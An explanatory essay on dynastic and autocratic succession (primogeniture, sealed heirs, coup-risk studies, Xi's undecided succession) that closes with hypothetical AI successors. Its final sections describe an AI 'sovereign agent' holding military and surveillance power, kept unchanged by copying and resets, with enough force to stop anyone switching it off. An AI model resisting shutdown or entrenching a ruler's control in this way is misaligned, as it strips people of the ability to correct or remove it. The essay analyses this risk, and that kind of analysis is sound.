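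Custom and law could differ for a long time. OUPblog calls the Capetian kings of France the most famous success of primogeniture, with about 300 years of unbroken father-to-son succession until 1328. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the same dynasty as an example of elective monarchy. Both descriptions are partly true, because the early Capetians kept the form of an election but had their sons crowned during their own lifetimes.

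Long reigns may also have made heirs safer. *Dynasties in Historical Political Economy* (Van Coppenolle and Smith, 2022) describes research by Abramson and Velasco Rivera, which found that the longer a ruler stayed in office, the more likely his son was to succeed him and the less likely his successor was to lose the throne. The proposed explanation is that rulers accumulate power over time and can pass some of it on. The research uses the random timing of natural deaths to estimate the effect on the successor's safety, and finds it at least as large as the effect associated with succession rules.

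### Civil wars, large families and the Chinese exception

A disputed succession can lead to civil war as well as a coup. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* quotes the abstract of another study by the same two researchers, covering 28 European states over 800 years. They looked at successions that followed a monarch's natural death, because including those caused by coups, which are already conflicts, would exaggerate the link between succession and civil war. Even successions after natural deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, and primogeniture reduced the risk of wars over the succession.

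Møller joined them for a 2022 book, *The Politics of Succession*, which uses data on more than 700 rulers in 27 states. Lyon (2023) reviewed it for medieval historians in *23.10.04, Kokkonen et al., The Politics of Succession*. The book again finds fewer depositions and civil wars under primogeniture. It also finds that a king's relatives were more likely to support him when nobody doubted that his eldest son would succeed.

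This may explain a difference between Europe and China. In Zhou's data, Chinese crown princes with many brothers came into conflict with the emperor more often. Van Coppenolle and Smith report that European monarchs between 1000 and 1799 were less likely to be deposed if they had larger families. In China each brother was a possible replacement for the heir, but where the eldest son's claim was secure, younger brothers were mostly a reserve in case he died. The two datasets measure different kinds of conflict, so this explanation is only plausible.

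One of Lyon's criticisms of the book is that it stops counting the Holy Roman Empire as a functioning state in 1356, although its princes went on electing emperors for centuries. Kokkonen and Sundell made the same choice in their earlier article, arguing that real power had passed to the princes. They treated the main principalities as separate states. Their results did not change when they moved the date to 1648.

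China is a larger problem for the theory. Lyon observes that the book compares Europe favourably with Islamic states, which did not practise primogeniture, but is more guarded about China. The book acknowledges that imperial China was one of the most stable states in history without the rule. China did have something like it in theory, since Confucian thinkers favoured the eldest son of the principal wife, but emperors often departed from this. A state can evidently survive many successions without primogeniture, though rivals still overthrew some Chinese emperors.

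### What an automatic heir costs

An heir young enough to wait may be too young to rule. When King John of England died in 1216, his successor, Henry III, was nine. According to OUPblog, the regent, William Marshal, had to fight a civil war and hold off a French prince who wanted the throne, while the boy's government repeatedly reconfirmed Magna Carta. The historian Christopher Tyerman considers child kings an inevitable result of hereditary succession.

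Child kings also complicate the figures. Kokkonen and Sundell count the child as the monarch and the regent as his servant, so if nobles overthrow the regent but leave the boy on the throne, the data show no deposition. This may partly explain their finding, which appears only in their own coding, that monarchs who took the throne young were somewhat safer.

Adult relatives caused a related problem in Ming China. The dynasty's founder, the Hongwu Emperor, insisted on the traditional order of succession, but his eldest son died before him, so the throne went to a sheltered grandson. Several of the new emperor's uncles were experienced and had armies, and one of them, the Prince of Yan, overthrew him in 1402. The rule had worked well enough for the Hongwu Emperor, who died in office, but it left his successor facing relatives who had strong reasons not to wait.

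Incompetent kings were another drawback of primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell find that primogeniture at first increased the risk that foreign enemies would depose a monarch, but reduced it after two or three centuries. They suggest that inexperienced rulers weakened the army at first, while internal peace slowly made the state stronger. Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout, ten survived to 1800, one (Mallorca) was conquered, and eight joined larger states through unions, mostly dynastic. None of the 11 states that kept to election or seniority throughout survived, and foreign invaders conquered nine. Kokkonen and Sundell rightly call this evidence tentative, since there are so few states and so many other reasons for losing a war.

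### Sons of kings and sons of presidents since 1900

Few absolute monarchies remain, but the pattern in them is similar. Kokkonen and Sundell examined 44 monarchs in nine states who came to power in the twentieth century or later. In Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which practised primogeniture, elites deposed none of the 11 monarchs. In the other six states, they deposed 11 of 33. But the 11 safe monarchs came from only three families, so some other advantage those families had could explain the difference.

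Jordan shows how much depends on whether rulers keep to primogeniture in practice. A 1952 law prescribes it but allows the king to name a brother instead. Kings have done so several times, so Kokkonen and Sundell classified Jordan as a case of appointment. Moroccan law lets the king pass over his eldest son for a younger one, but no king had used this power, so they counted Morocco under primogeniture.

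Most modern autocrats are presidents, generals or party leaders with no hereditary title to pass on. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee examined when elites accept a ruler's son, using data on 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs and had ruled for at least three years. Tullock's account suggests that elites will accept a son when the alternative is a fight, so a son should appeal less to elites who already have another way to agree on a leader.

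Brownlee found 22 cases in which a hereditary succession was possible and divided them by whether the ruling party existed before the ruler took power. In seven cases the ruler came first, so no party had experience choosing a leader. Five of these rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases the party came first, and only three rulers managed to install a son. Knowing which came first is enough to predict the outcome in 17 of the 22 cases, or 77 percent.

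This supports the part of Tullock's argument about the elite. Officials with no procedure for choosing a leader seem to accept the ruler's son as an obvious candidate, even in a republic where he has no legal claim. But Brownlee did not test whether grooming a son made the father safer, which depends partly on the constitutional rules of modern dictatorships.

Brownlee gives examples of dangerous relatives. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, repeatedly sent his brother abroad after the brother plotted to take power in the 1930s. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle Francisco Macías Nguema in 1979. The brothers fit Tullock's argument. Obiang fits it less well, because he overthrew his uncle instead of waiting to succeed him, even though he was 18 years younger, nearly the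 age gap of a father and son.

### Keeping the heir's name sealed

A ruler without a settled law of succession can try to keep his choice of heir secret. Under sealed designation, he writes down the heir's name and locks it away, with instructions to open it when he dies. China's Yongzheng Emperor introduced this system in 1723, a year after he won the long rivalry among Kangxi's sons. He put the name in a box behind a tablet in one of the main palace halls and kept a second copy elsewhere so that officials could compare the two. When he died in 1735, the papers named his son Hongli, who became the Qianlong Emperor.

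Keeping the choice of heir secret removes much of what makes a crown prince dangerous. A man who does not know that he is the heir cannot use the title to attract followers, and neither could an AI system that remained inactive until the ruler's death. The ruler can also change his mind without humiliating anyone or frightening an heir into rebellion. But if he gives one son all the important ceremonies and commands, courtiers will infer that this son is the heir, and the crown prince problem will return.

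The elite benefits less from the arrangement. Its members know that the ruler has named an heir, which may discourage them from fighting over the throne later, but they don't know whether the new ruler will be friendly to them. Each possible heir and his supporters have a reason to keep competing for the ruler's favour, and those who think they have lost may act before anyone opens the box.

An heir named in secret has had no time to build support. In Zhou's model, an openly named heir with a strength of 0.5 and institutional protection of 0.3 has an 80 percent chance of inheriting. A secret heir with a strength of only 0.1 has a 40 percent chance with the same protection, and would need protection of 0.7 to match the open heir. Sealed designation therefore works best in countries where people already greatly respect the procedure, and those countries may need it less.

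People also have to be able to trust the document. After China's First Emperor died in 210 BC, conspirators at court forged an edict ordering his eldest son, Fusu, to kill himself, and Fusu obeyed. Yongzheng's second copy made this kind of fraud harder, but someone still had to guard both copies and read them out honestly. Only four Qing emperors came to the throne through sealed designation. None of them had to fight a brother for it, but four cases are too few to show that the system was the reason.

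Oman used a version of sealed designation until 2021. Sultan Qaboos had no children and left the name of his preferred successor in a sealed letter. By law, the ruling family had three days to agree on a new sultan and would turn to the letter if it could not. When Qaboos died in January 2020, the family opened the letter straight away and accepted the man it named, his cousin Haitham bin Tariq, the minister of heritage and culture.

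The handover was peaceful, but a year later Haitham replaced the system that had brought him to power. He created the post of crown prince and reserved it for the sultan's eldest son, which made his own son Theyazin, then aged 30, the first to hold it. The change was meant to prevent disputes within the family and to reassure investors by making clear who the next sultan would be.

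## Whether naming an heir protects modern dictators

Most modern dictators have no official heir like Oman's new crown prince. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, Lee (2026) finds that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor in place only about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023. Hereditary succession was rarer, at about 3 percent. Yet several political scientists have concluded that an heir, or at least a rule about who takes over, makes a dictator safer.

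### The heir as a barrier to other plotters

The crown prince problem involves only a ruler and his heir. In *The prince—or better no prince?*, Konrad and Mui (2017) analyze a game that adds a duke who also wants the throne. If the king appoints the prince as his successor, the prince becomes a more dangerous rival to him, which they call the elevated threat effect. But the prince now expects to inherit, so he helps the king fight off the duke. They call this the barrier effect, because the duke has to defeat the prince as well as the king.

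An invented example shows how the barrier works. Suppose the duke values the throne at 10, loses 5 if a coup fails and has a 40 percent chance of defeating the king. If he has no hope of inheriting, waiting is worth nothing to him and a coup is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so he attempts one. If he would also have to defeat a prince, with a 50 percent chance of success, his overall chance falls to 20 percent. The coup is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so he stays loyal.

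A king gains from naming an heir only if the heir is less of a danger to him than the coups the heir prevents. Konrad and Mui find conditions under which he gains and can also keep a larger share of the profits of ruling.

Lee objects that the prince in this game can never join forces with the duke. In a real regime, a general with troops but no claim to rule and an heir with a claim but few troops could help each other, so this assumption probably makes naming an heir look safer than it is. The game also drops a prince whom the king does not appoint, whereas a real candidate would stay at court as another possible plotter. Leaving out that threat probably makes naming an heir look more dangerous than it is.

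### The evidence that succession rules work

In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein found that dictators whose regimes had institutionalised succession rules were less likely to face coup attempts. They argue that such rules give some ambitious insiders more to gain by waiting than by plotting, which makes it harder for the remaining plotters to organise.

Lee explains how this might happen. A coup usually needs several people, who have to trust each other not to inform the ruler. A line of succession makes informing more rewarding, because those who expose a plot can move up the line. It also gives the rest of the elite a reason to defend the ruler against his own heir, since one of them may take the heir's place.

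Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a dictator who faces few plots may find it easier to accept succession rules. Frantz and Stein tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that influences whether a regime has succession rules and affects coups only through those rules. If the factor is linked to coups, the rules must be the reason. It is hard to be sure that any political factor meets this condition. A strong ruling party, for example, would not, because it may both encourage succession rules and prevent coups directly.

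In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) collected data on constitutional rules in African autocracies and found that regimes that formally made the vice president the successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. Meng argues that a good succession rule has to reduce the threat of coups against the ruler and give the successor enough power to take over. A vice president has access to state resources, which discourages other factions from challenging him. Naming a successor who has no power base is ineffective.

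Fewer coup attempts benefit the ruler while he is alive, but more peaceful transitions may help only his heir and the elite. *Institutions as Insurance*, a self-published paper, offers some evidence on what happened to the successors of 59 leaders who died in office. It reports that two of 30 successors (6.7 percent) later lost power irregularly where succession was institutionalised, compared with 13 of 29 (44.8 percent) elsewhere.

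The paper treats these deaths as a natural experiment. But even if the timing of a leader's death is random, countries with settled rules of succession may also have stronger parties or more obedient armies, and either could protect a new leader.

### Which rulers dare to name an heir

The same difficulty affects the claim that heirs protect rulers. In a hypothetical group of 200 dictators, half are secure, with a 2 percent yearly risk of a coup, and half are insecure, with a 10 percent risk. The table shows what a researcher who could not tell the two groups apart would see.

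| Who names an heir | True effect of an heir | Coup risk with an heir | Coup risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 secure and 20 insecure rulers | None | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| 20 secure and 60 insecure rulers | Halves the risk | 4.0% | 4.7% |

In the first row, heirs appear to reduce the risk by almost half although they have no effect. In the second, heirs do halve the risk, but the comparison shows almost no benefit because the rulers in greatest danger are the ones who name heirs. This selection problem can make heirs look more or less protective than they are, depending on whether safer or more endangered rulers are more likely to name one.

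Meng expects rulers in danger to name a successor, because a secure leader who anticipates a smooth handover does not need a succession policy. Sharman argues the opposite in a working paper, *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (2023). The vice presidency is a valuable reward for an ally, but it satisfies only him and anyone he shares it with. A weak ruler usually has to win over whole factions, and seats in a legislature or ruling party are better for that. A weak ruler is also less able to survive a coup by his heir. A ruler who firmly controls the army can offer the reward and accept the risk.

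To test this, Sharman first estimated the risk of a successful coup for 2,400 country-years, each covering one country in one year, across 103 countries between 1961 and 2006. The estimates come from a random forest, a method that combines many simple decision trees. Each of the 1,000 trees repeatedly splits a random sample of country-years by characteristics such as the ruler's age or the size of the economy, to separate years with coups from years without. The forest uses 23 characteristics. Each country-year's estimate comes only from trees built without it, so the estimate doesn't draw on that country-year's known outcome.

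The model is fairly accurate. Given a random year with a coup and a random year without one, it assigns the coup year the higher risk 89 percent of the time.

Sharman then found that countries were less likely to have a vice president when their own coup risk was higher. When the risk rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of having a vice president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. This is a substantial change, since only 20 percent of country-years had a vice president. Higher risk also went with fewer vice presidents under several other statistical methods.

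A rough calculation from these results puts the estimated coup risk about 2 percentage points lower in years with a vice president than in years without one in the same country. The average across the sample was about 4 percent. The 23 characteristics used for the estimate do not include having a vice president, so any deterrent effect he has would not directly lower it. A study that ignored this difference in risk could therefore find a sizeable protective effect because of selection, even if vice presidents prevented no coups.

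El Salvador illustrates both the result and a problem with it. Its estimated coup risk rose from a negligible level in 1975 to about 20 percent in 1979, when officers seized power, and about 45 percent in 1980. The new junta suspended the vice presidency and did not fill it again until December 1980. By 1981 the estimated risk had fallen to 11 percent. Sharman takes this as an example of a regime that has a vice president only when coups are unlikely.

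But a junta may have no vice president simply because it has just thrown out the constitution. Such upheaval also raises the estimated risk of another coup, so a high risk and the lack of a vice president can occur together even if nobody fears an heir. When one version of the analysis controls for whether there is a legislature or a ruling party, the link between risk and vice presidents becomes stronger. That answers part of the objection, although a more direct test would exclude the years just after a coup.

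The random forest also leaves out a ruler's control over the army, which Sharman considers most important to the ruler's security. It includes the army's size and budget, but a large army may be loyal or disloyal. And only 39 of the 102 countries in the second stage gained or lost a vice president during the period, so the evidence about when rulers change their minds comes from those 39.

A vice president is not always the man the ruler wants to succeed him. Robert Mugabe, who ruled Zimbabwe until 2017, kept his preferred candidate out of the vice presidency for years. A dictator can also groom a son who holds no office, and these data would then show no heir.

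### The people whom the ruler passes over

A ruler who names an heir also tells everyone else that they will not inherit. Sharman argues that this can provoke a coup, because a disappointed candidate may have no other way to rule. Lee makes the same point with a formal model in which those passed over may attack before the heir can consolidate his position.

A variation on the duke example shows this. Suppose that with no heir named, the duke's hope of inheriting makes waiting worth 2. A coup is worth only 1, so he waits. The king then names a weak prince, whom the duke would have a 90 percent chance of defeating. His overall chance of a successful coup falls only from 40 to 36 percent, and the coup is still worth 0.36 × 15 − 5 = 0.4. But waiting is now worth nothing because he no longer hopes to inherit, so he strikes.

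Something similar may have happened in Egypt. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) note in *After Putin* that many observers trace the elite discontent that preceded Hosni Mubarak's fall in 2011 to his plan for his son Gamal to succeed him. Mass protests were also under way, so it is hard to tell how much the plan contributed to his fall.

In Lee's basic model, naming an heir helps the ruler only in the narrow set of cases where the heir has enough to gain from waiting and would otherwise have been a serious threat. In an extended version, other plotters cannot tell whether a new heir is secretly loyal to the ruler, so they hesitate to approach him. An heir who would have joined them may then give up on plotting because he has no partners. So a ruler can sometimes benefit from promoting a man he does not trust, provided everyone else thinks the ruler trusts him.

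Even people who do not want to rule may have reason to worry about an heir. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that personalist dictators, who share little power with a party or army, help their heirs build a following from outside the inner circle. Once in office, the heir relies on these newcomers and pushes aside his predecessor's closest associates. Later he turns on some of the newcomers too. If insiders expect this, naming an heir will not reassure them that their rewards will continue.

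Whether an heir protects a ruler depends on how the heir and the disappointed candidates behave. Counting coups in regimes with and without heirs cannot settle the question, because a ruler's security may affect whether he has an heir. Researchers would need cases in which something else determined this. Wang's comparison of monarchs with and without sons comes closest, but presidents can choose heirs from outside their families, so its findings may not apply to them.

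### Keeping several candidates in play

Mexico's ruling party found a way to name an heir while giving neither him nor his rivals much time to act. Under the *dedazo*, or tap of the finger, each outgoing president chose his successor from his cabinet. According to Sharman, the president pretended that three or four ministers were still in contention, even if he had already decided. He waited as long as possible before telling the party, which then united behind his choice before the losers could respond. Between 1934 and 2000 the system produced 11 peaceful transfers of power, one every six years.

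This is close to what Taylor's model predicts for a ruler who cares somewhat about the future, since the field of candidates stays open for most of the term and then narrows abruptly. All the ministers had a reason to please the president while they still had a chance of succeeding him. Once he had chosen an heir, that heir had only a short wait and little to gain from a coup.

A dictator who rules for life would find the *dedazo* hard to copy. Mexican presidents could serve only one six-year term, so everyone knew when they had to choose a successor. A dictator who wants to wait until just before his death has to guess when he will die, and a stroke could leave him with several eager candidates and no decision. The *dedazo* also required a party strong enough to make the losers accept the result. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former state governor, left the party over how it chose its candidates,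 but he challenged it in the 1988 presidential election rather than with soldiers.

The Ottoman Empire shows what can happen when no one makes the final choice of heir. For two centuries it had no formal rule of succession. The sultan sent his sons to govern different provinces, and when he died they raced to the capital. The one who won over the court and the army became sultan, and the others were killed.

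### How often a ruler's death ends the regime

The case for naming an heir assumes that a ruler's death is dangerous for his regime. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. It defines a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing, so a regime can survive a change of leader. The table gives the paper's main results, as reported in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016).

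| | Natural death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year of exit | 6% | 32% |

They attribute the difference to the elite that a ruler leaves behind when he dies in office. Its members chose to support him, often for many years, and want to keep their privileges, so they have good reason to agree quickly on a new ruler. Even when a regime did collapse after a ruler's death, another dictatorship followed in 70 percent of cases.

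Comparing death with other ways rulers leave power makes it look especially harmless, because those include the coups and revolts that bring regimes down. A more useful comparison is between the year after a ruler's death and an ordinary year, though the figures allow only a rough estimate. About 13 percent of regimes fell within a year of the death, and about 13 percent of the survivors fell over the next four years, or roughly 3 percent a year. The first year was thus about four times as dangerous as a typical later one. This estimate rests on only about ten collapses in the first year and nine in the following four, but it suggests that a ruler's death raises the risk of collapse, even though most regimes survive it.

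The figures also exclude rulers whose generals overthrew them because they were dying, since the data count those exits as coups. A good succession plan might have kept such generals loyal, but a study of natural deaths would not measure that benefit.

Coups are fairly uncommon, however, against rulers who have already lasted a long time. *After Putin*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, covers non-monarchic authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1992 and 2019 after at least 20 years in office. Death in office accounted for 31 percent of their exits, revolts for 24 percent and coups for only 10 percent. Among personalist leaders aged 65 or older, half died in office. An heir who prevented every coup would therefore have protected these long-serving rulers from only one of the less common ways of losing power.

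An heir may matter more to a regime's survival when the ruler has weakened every other source of power. According to Good Authority, 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of dictatorships with a strong party or another established way of managing succession. But if the ruler has overridden the rules for decades, his choice of heir may carry little weight after he dies.

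The elite can also ignore the official successor and still avoid a crisis. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power passed smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, although the constitution gave it to the chairman of the Senate. Sharman notes that in Chad and Togo, sons succeeded their dead fathers even though the constitution named someone else.

A ruler who mainly wants his regime to survive him therefore probably needs an heir, human or AI, less than he thinks. He may have more reason to worry about his policies or his family. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but remained the powerful chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out and arrested some of his allies. The elite rushed to declare loyalty to Tokayev, and Nazarbayev's family lost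 much of its wealth and status.

### Xi Jinping's undecided succession

The Chinese Communist Party marked out Xi Jinping as Hu Jintao's successor in 2007, and he took over the party and the military in 2012. McGregor and Blanchette, in *After Xi*, consider this the only time the party's new norms for transferring power worked in full.

Xi has not repeated the arrangement for his own successor. Two younger officials had careers that made them potential heirs. In 2017, the authorities detained one of them, Sun Zhengcai, on suspicion of corruption, and the other, Hu Chunhua, was not promoted to the party's top committee. The following year Xi abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In October 2022 he began a third term as party leader, again without an obvious heir among his senior colleagues.

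Earlier Chinese leaders had little success with the heirs they chose. Besides Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, McGregor and Blanchette mention Hua Guofeng, who succeeded Mao but soon lost power to Deng Xiaoping. Deng then picked Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang to lead the party, and both were ousted in the late 1980s. Anyone Xi named would know this history, and so would the officials deciding whether to support him.

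Xi's silence about a successor fits poorly with Sharman's argument, because a ruler who dominates both the party and the army should be able to name an heir safely. It fits better with Meng's view that a secure ruler has little reason to arrange his succession, though one case is not enough to decide between them. Before the 2022 congress, McGregor and Blanchette thought that Xi's concentration of power was making a succession crisis more likely.

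The party survived such a crisis after Mao died in 1976, but within weeks his successor had arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, the Gang of Four. A senior official today can expect the party to survive Xi's departure and still fear being imprisoned afterward.

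## What an AI successor would have to do

That official wants a successor who will leave him alone. Xi presumably wants one who can take control of the party and the army and then continue his policies. Between them, they expect an heir to do three jobs. While the ruler is alive, the heir lets the elite know who will rule next. When the ruler dies, the heir takes power before anyone else can. Afterwards, the heir governs as the ruler would have wished.

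Human heirs often manage some of these jobs and fail at others. Haitham of Oman couldn't reassure anyone in advance, because his name was in a sealed letter, but he took over without a fight. The Hongwu Emperor's grandson was the known heir and still lost the throne to his uncle. Tokayev took over smoothly in Kazakhstan and kept power, but he turned on the man who had chosen him.

The jobs also depend on one another. The elite will only count on an heir who looks able to hold power, so an AI system that seemed unlikely to hold it would not reassure them, even if it would have governed faithfully.

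### Four forms of AI successor

An AI successor could take at least four forms, all still hypothetical. A likeness imitates the ruler's face and voice and speaks in his name. An adviser answers questions and drafts plans for a human heir, who makes the decisions. A standing-orders system carries out instructions the ruler left behind, through the bureaucracy and the armed forces. A sovereign agent makes new decisions itself, and no human has the authority to overrule it.

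In *The AI president*, Al Lily (2024) similarly sorts possible AI leaders into a President, a Dictator, a Minister and a Consultant, partly by how binding the AI's decisions are. That criterion is the most useful one here, because if a human can ignore the AI, the elite will care about that human.

| Form | Gives the elite someone to expect | Holds power when the ruler dies | Governs as he wished | Needs a human heir |
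|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | No | Briefly, if the death stays secret | No | Yes |
| Adviser | No | No | Partly, if the heir listens | Yes |
| Standing-orders system | Possibly | If soldiers and officials obey it | In cases he foresaw | Not necessarily |
| Sovereign agent | Possibly | If soldiers and officials obey it | If its aims stay fixed | No |

*Synthetic Sovereign*, a 2025 article in The Diplomat, imagines an AI likeness of Kim Jong Un, trained on recordings of him, that could produce speeches, inspections and military orders after his death. State media already control nearly everything North Koreans see, and the article suggests that even top officials might not know whether Kim was alive. The idea also fits the regime's past practice, since the 1998 constitution made the dead Kim Il Sung "Eternal President" and abolished the office for everyone else. The scenario is speculative,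 and the article offers no evidence that North Korea has such a plan.

Even if a deepfake of Kim fooled people, somebody would have to decide what it said. The Diplomat's article partly concedes this by suggesting that a deepfake could give the regime time to pick another figurehead. North Korea still needed a living ruler after it made Kim Il Sung eternal president, and his son Kim Jong Il held the real power. The conspirators who forged the First Emperor's edict hid his death until they were back in the capital, and a deepfake could likewise hide a succession for a while. But it would not let the generals know in advance who would be giving the orders.

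An AI adviser does not solve the crown prince problem, because the human heir still wants the throne, still has followers and still fears dismissal. But it could reduce the drawbacks of one known solution, primogeniture. Tullock's case for primogeniture depends on the heir being young enough to wait, but the rule occasionally puts a child or a fool on the throne. If good advice made such kings less harmful, nobles would have less reason to prefer an experienced uncle. The adviser might also remind the new king of his father's intentions, though the king could ignore the reminders.

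A likeness and an adviser both need a human heir, so neither can replace the person the ruler fears. Only a standing-orders system or a sovereign agent could.

### Ruling by standing orders or by a sovereign agent

A ruler could start a standing-orders system while he was alive. It might pay the generals' salaries, promote officers by a published formula and require two approvals before a garrison could draw ammunition. The elite could watch it carry out his promises for years, a record that a human heir can't offer before he takes power. When the ruler died, the system could continue these tasks with no visible change.

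Governments have already built some of the systems an AI successor would need. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help to entrench authoritarian practices under different kinds of regime, and finds recurring features that include centralised data, heavy reliance on automation and close ties to administrative and military infrastructure. These features do not necessarily depend on advanced or even accurate AI. A ruler could automate his payroll and his informers' reports without a breakthrough in AI, but getting soldiers to obey a system against their own commander would be much harder than using it to pay them.

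The Soviet Union built a system to act if its leaders were killed, but it covered only one decision. From 1985, the Perimeter system could launch a nuclear counterattack after an enemy strike had killed the leadership (David Hoffman, *The Dead Hand*, 2009). Its designers considered making it fully automatic, but the version that entered service left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. Those officers had a narrow question to answer and instruments to help them. A system that had to run a country would face thousands of questions without sensors built to help answer them.

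The sovereign agent is meant to deal with such questions. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes the idea in an article on how a dictatorship might become permanent. A dictator could direct an advanced AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death and give it full control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources. An AI that already controlled these would have no trouble taking power. In Zhou's terms, it would have great strength of its own and little need for institutional protection, while the opposite would be true of an AI that had only a decree appointing it.

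The nearest official use of AI falls well short of this. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services, as a minister responsible for public procurement. Albania holds competitive elections, and the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In Al Lily's terms, Diella has the title of an AI Minister, but a human politician kept the legal authority.

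### Succession as a source of change

A sovereign agent is attractive mostly for the third job, governing as the dead ruler wished. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that human successors do this so badly that their failure has limited the damage done by totalitarian regimes, autocracies that try to control the whole of their subjects' lives.

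In extracts from a draft posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether regimes like Stalin's, Mao's and Hitler's were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao, and Hitler's regime ended in military defeat. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity." To last, a regime has to find new leaders as committed as the old ones. But while freer countries exist, it also has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall behind. What they learn tends to weaken their faith in the system.

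In a later post on Econlib (2010), he applied this to the Soviet collapse, arguing that Gorbachev's generation of Communists were too half-hearted to kill on the scale that he thinks would have kept them in power. This account leaves out the economy and the nationalist movements in the Soviet republics. It also has to cover more than thirty years and several changes of leader between Stalin's death and Gorbachev's rise. Some of those changes made the government stricter, as when Brezhnev tightened the censorship that Khrushchev had relaxed.

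North Korea is a harder case for Caplan. Power there has passed from father to son twice without much loosening of control. That may be because the country is unusually closed, which would fit Caplan's argument about outside influences, or because a son whose only claim to rule is his descent can't safely criticise his father. Either way, a regime can sometimes preserve its character across a succession without new technology.

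Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that most regimes survive the death of a ruler in office. This is compatible with Caplan's argument, which concerns what the surviving regime does next. The party that outlived Mao, for example, soon abandoned much of what he had stood for. A ruler who wants only to die peacefully has little reason to mind this, but it may matter a great deal to one who cares about his legacy, as the ruler in Zhou's model does.

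He therefore warned that "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession." The published chapter gives a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His conditional estimates suggest that he thinks politics matters more than technology. The probability drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. He is open that these figures are guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

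### How an AI might preserve a ruler's aims

Caplan's chapter discussed technology such as genetic screening. Later writers have applied the same worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. 80,000 Hours says the most extensive discussion it has seen of how a ruler could entrench his control with AI is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

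The argument for an AI successor starts from the fact that a dying ruler cannot pass his convictions to his son intact. He can, however, leave a very large record of his decisions and his reasons for them. An AI system trained to act on that record is a file, so engineers can copy it exactly, even a hundred years later.

Storage does fail, but error correction deals with that. Suppose the regime keeps three copies in different cities, and any given passage has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in each copy every year. Once a year a program compares the copies and restores any that disagrees with the other two. The passage is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same place in the same year, which has a probability of about

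3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three in a trillion. More copies make it smaller still.

A working system may also change as it learns. The regime could test it regularly against the stored original, and restart it from that original if the two decided the same cases differently. The system would not age, so nobody would have to choose its successor. It would also need enough force to stop anyone from switching it off.

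Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution built like this could competently pursue almost any set of values until some outside force stopped it. They think it could last for millions of years if it had the support of most of the world's economic and military power. An ordinary autocrat could not get anywhere near that much support, because he has foreign enemies and shares power at home with generals he doesn't fully trust. But he might still want an institution that would last only fifty years.

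*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument from the heir to his supporters. A regime can never be sure that its human followers will stay loyal, but permanent loyalty should be much easier to secure from AI ones. If AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials, an AI heir would have fewer people to win over. But the ruler would have to build this automated state first, while he still needed the generals it would replace.

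Even people who take this possibility seriously are unsure about it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy." 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 percent. Its estimate includes a 5 percent chance that a dictator would succeed if the technology made success possible and he tried. It expects the rest of the world to resist him, and it is very uncertain about all its figures.

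### What exact copying leaves unsolved

Error correction preserves the words of an instruction, but those words may not settle what to do. Hua Guofeng came close to governing by standing orders when he succeeded Mao. In 1977 his supporters pledged to uphold whatever policies Mao had decided and follow whatever instructions he had given. Deng's supporters replied with the slogan "seek truth from facts", which Mao had also used. Both sides had accurate copies of Mao's works but drew opposite conclusions about what to do in 1978.

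An AI heir would also have to interpret its instructions. "Keep the army loyal" might mean raising its pay or purging its officers. The ruler might have wanted one in some years and the other in others, for reasons he never wrote down. Al Lily writes that a major drawback of AI leaders is that the programmer's abilities and intentions will always limit them. A ruler would face this problem indirectly, because he would have to explain what he wants to programmers who may be afraid to ask whether he has contradicted himself.

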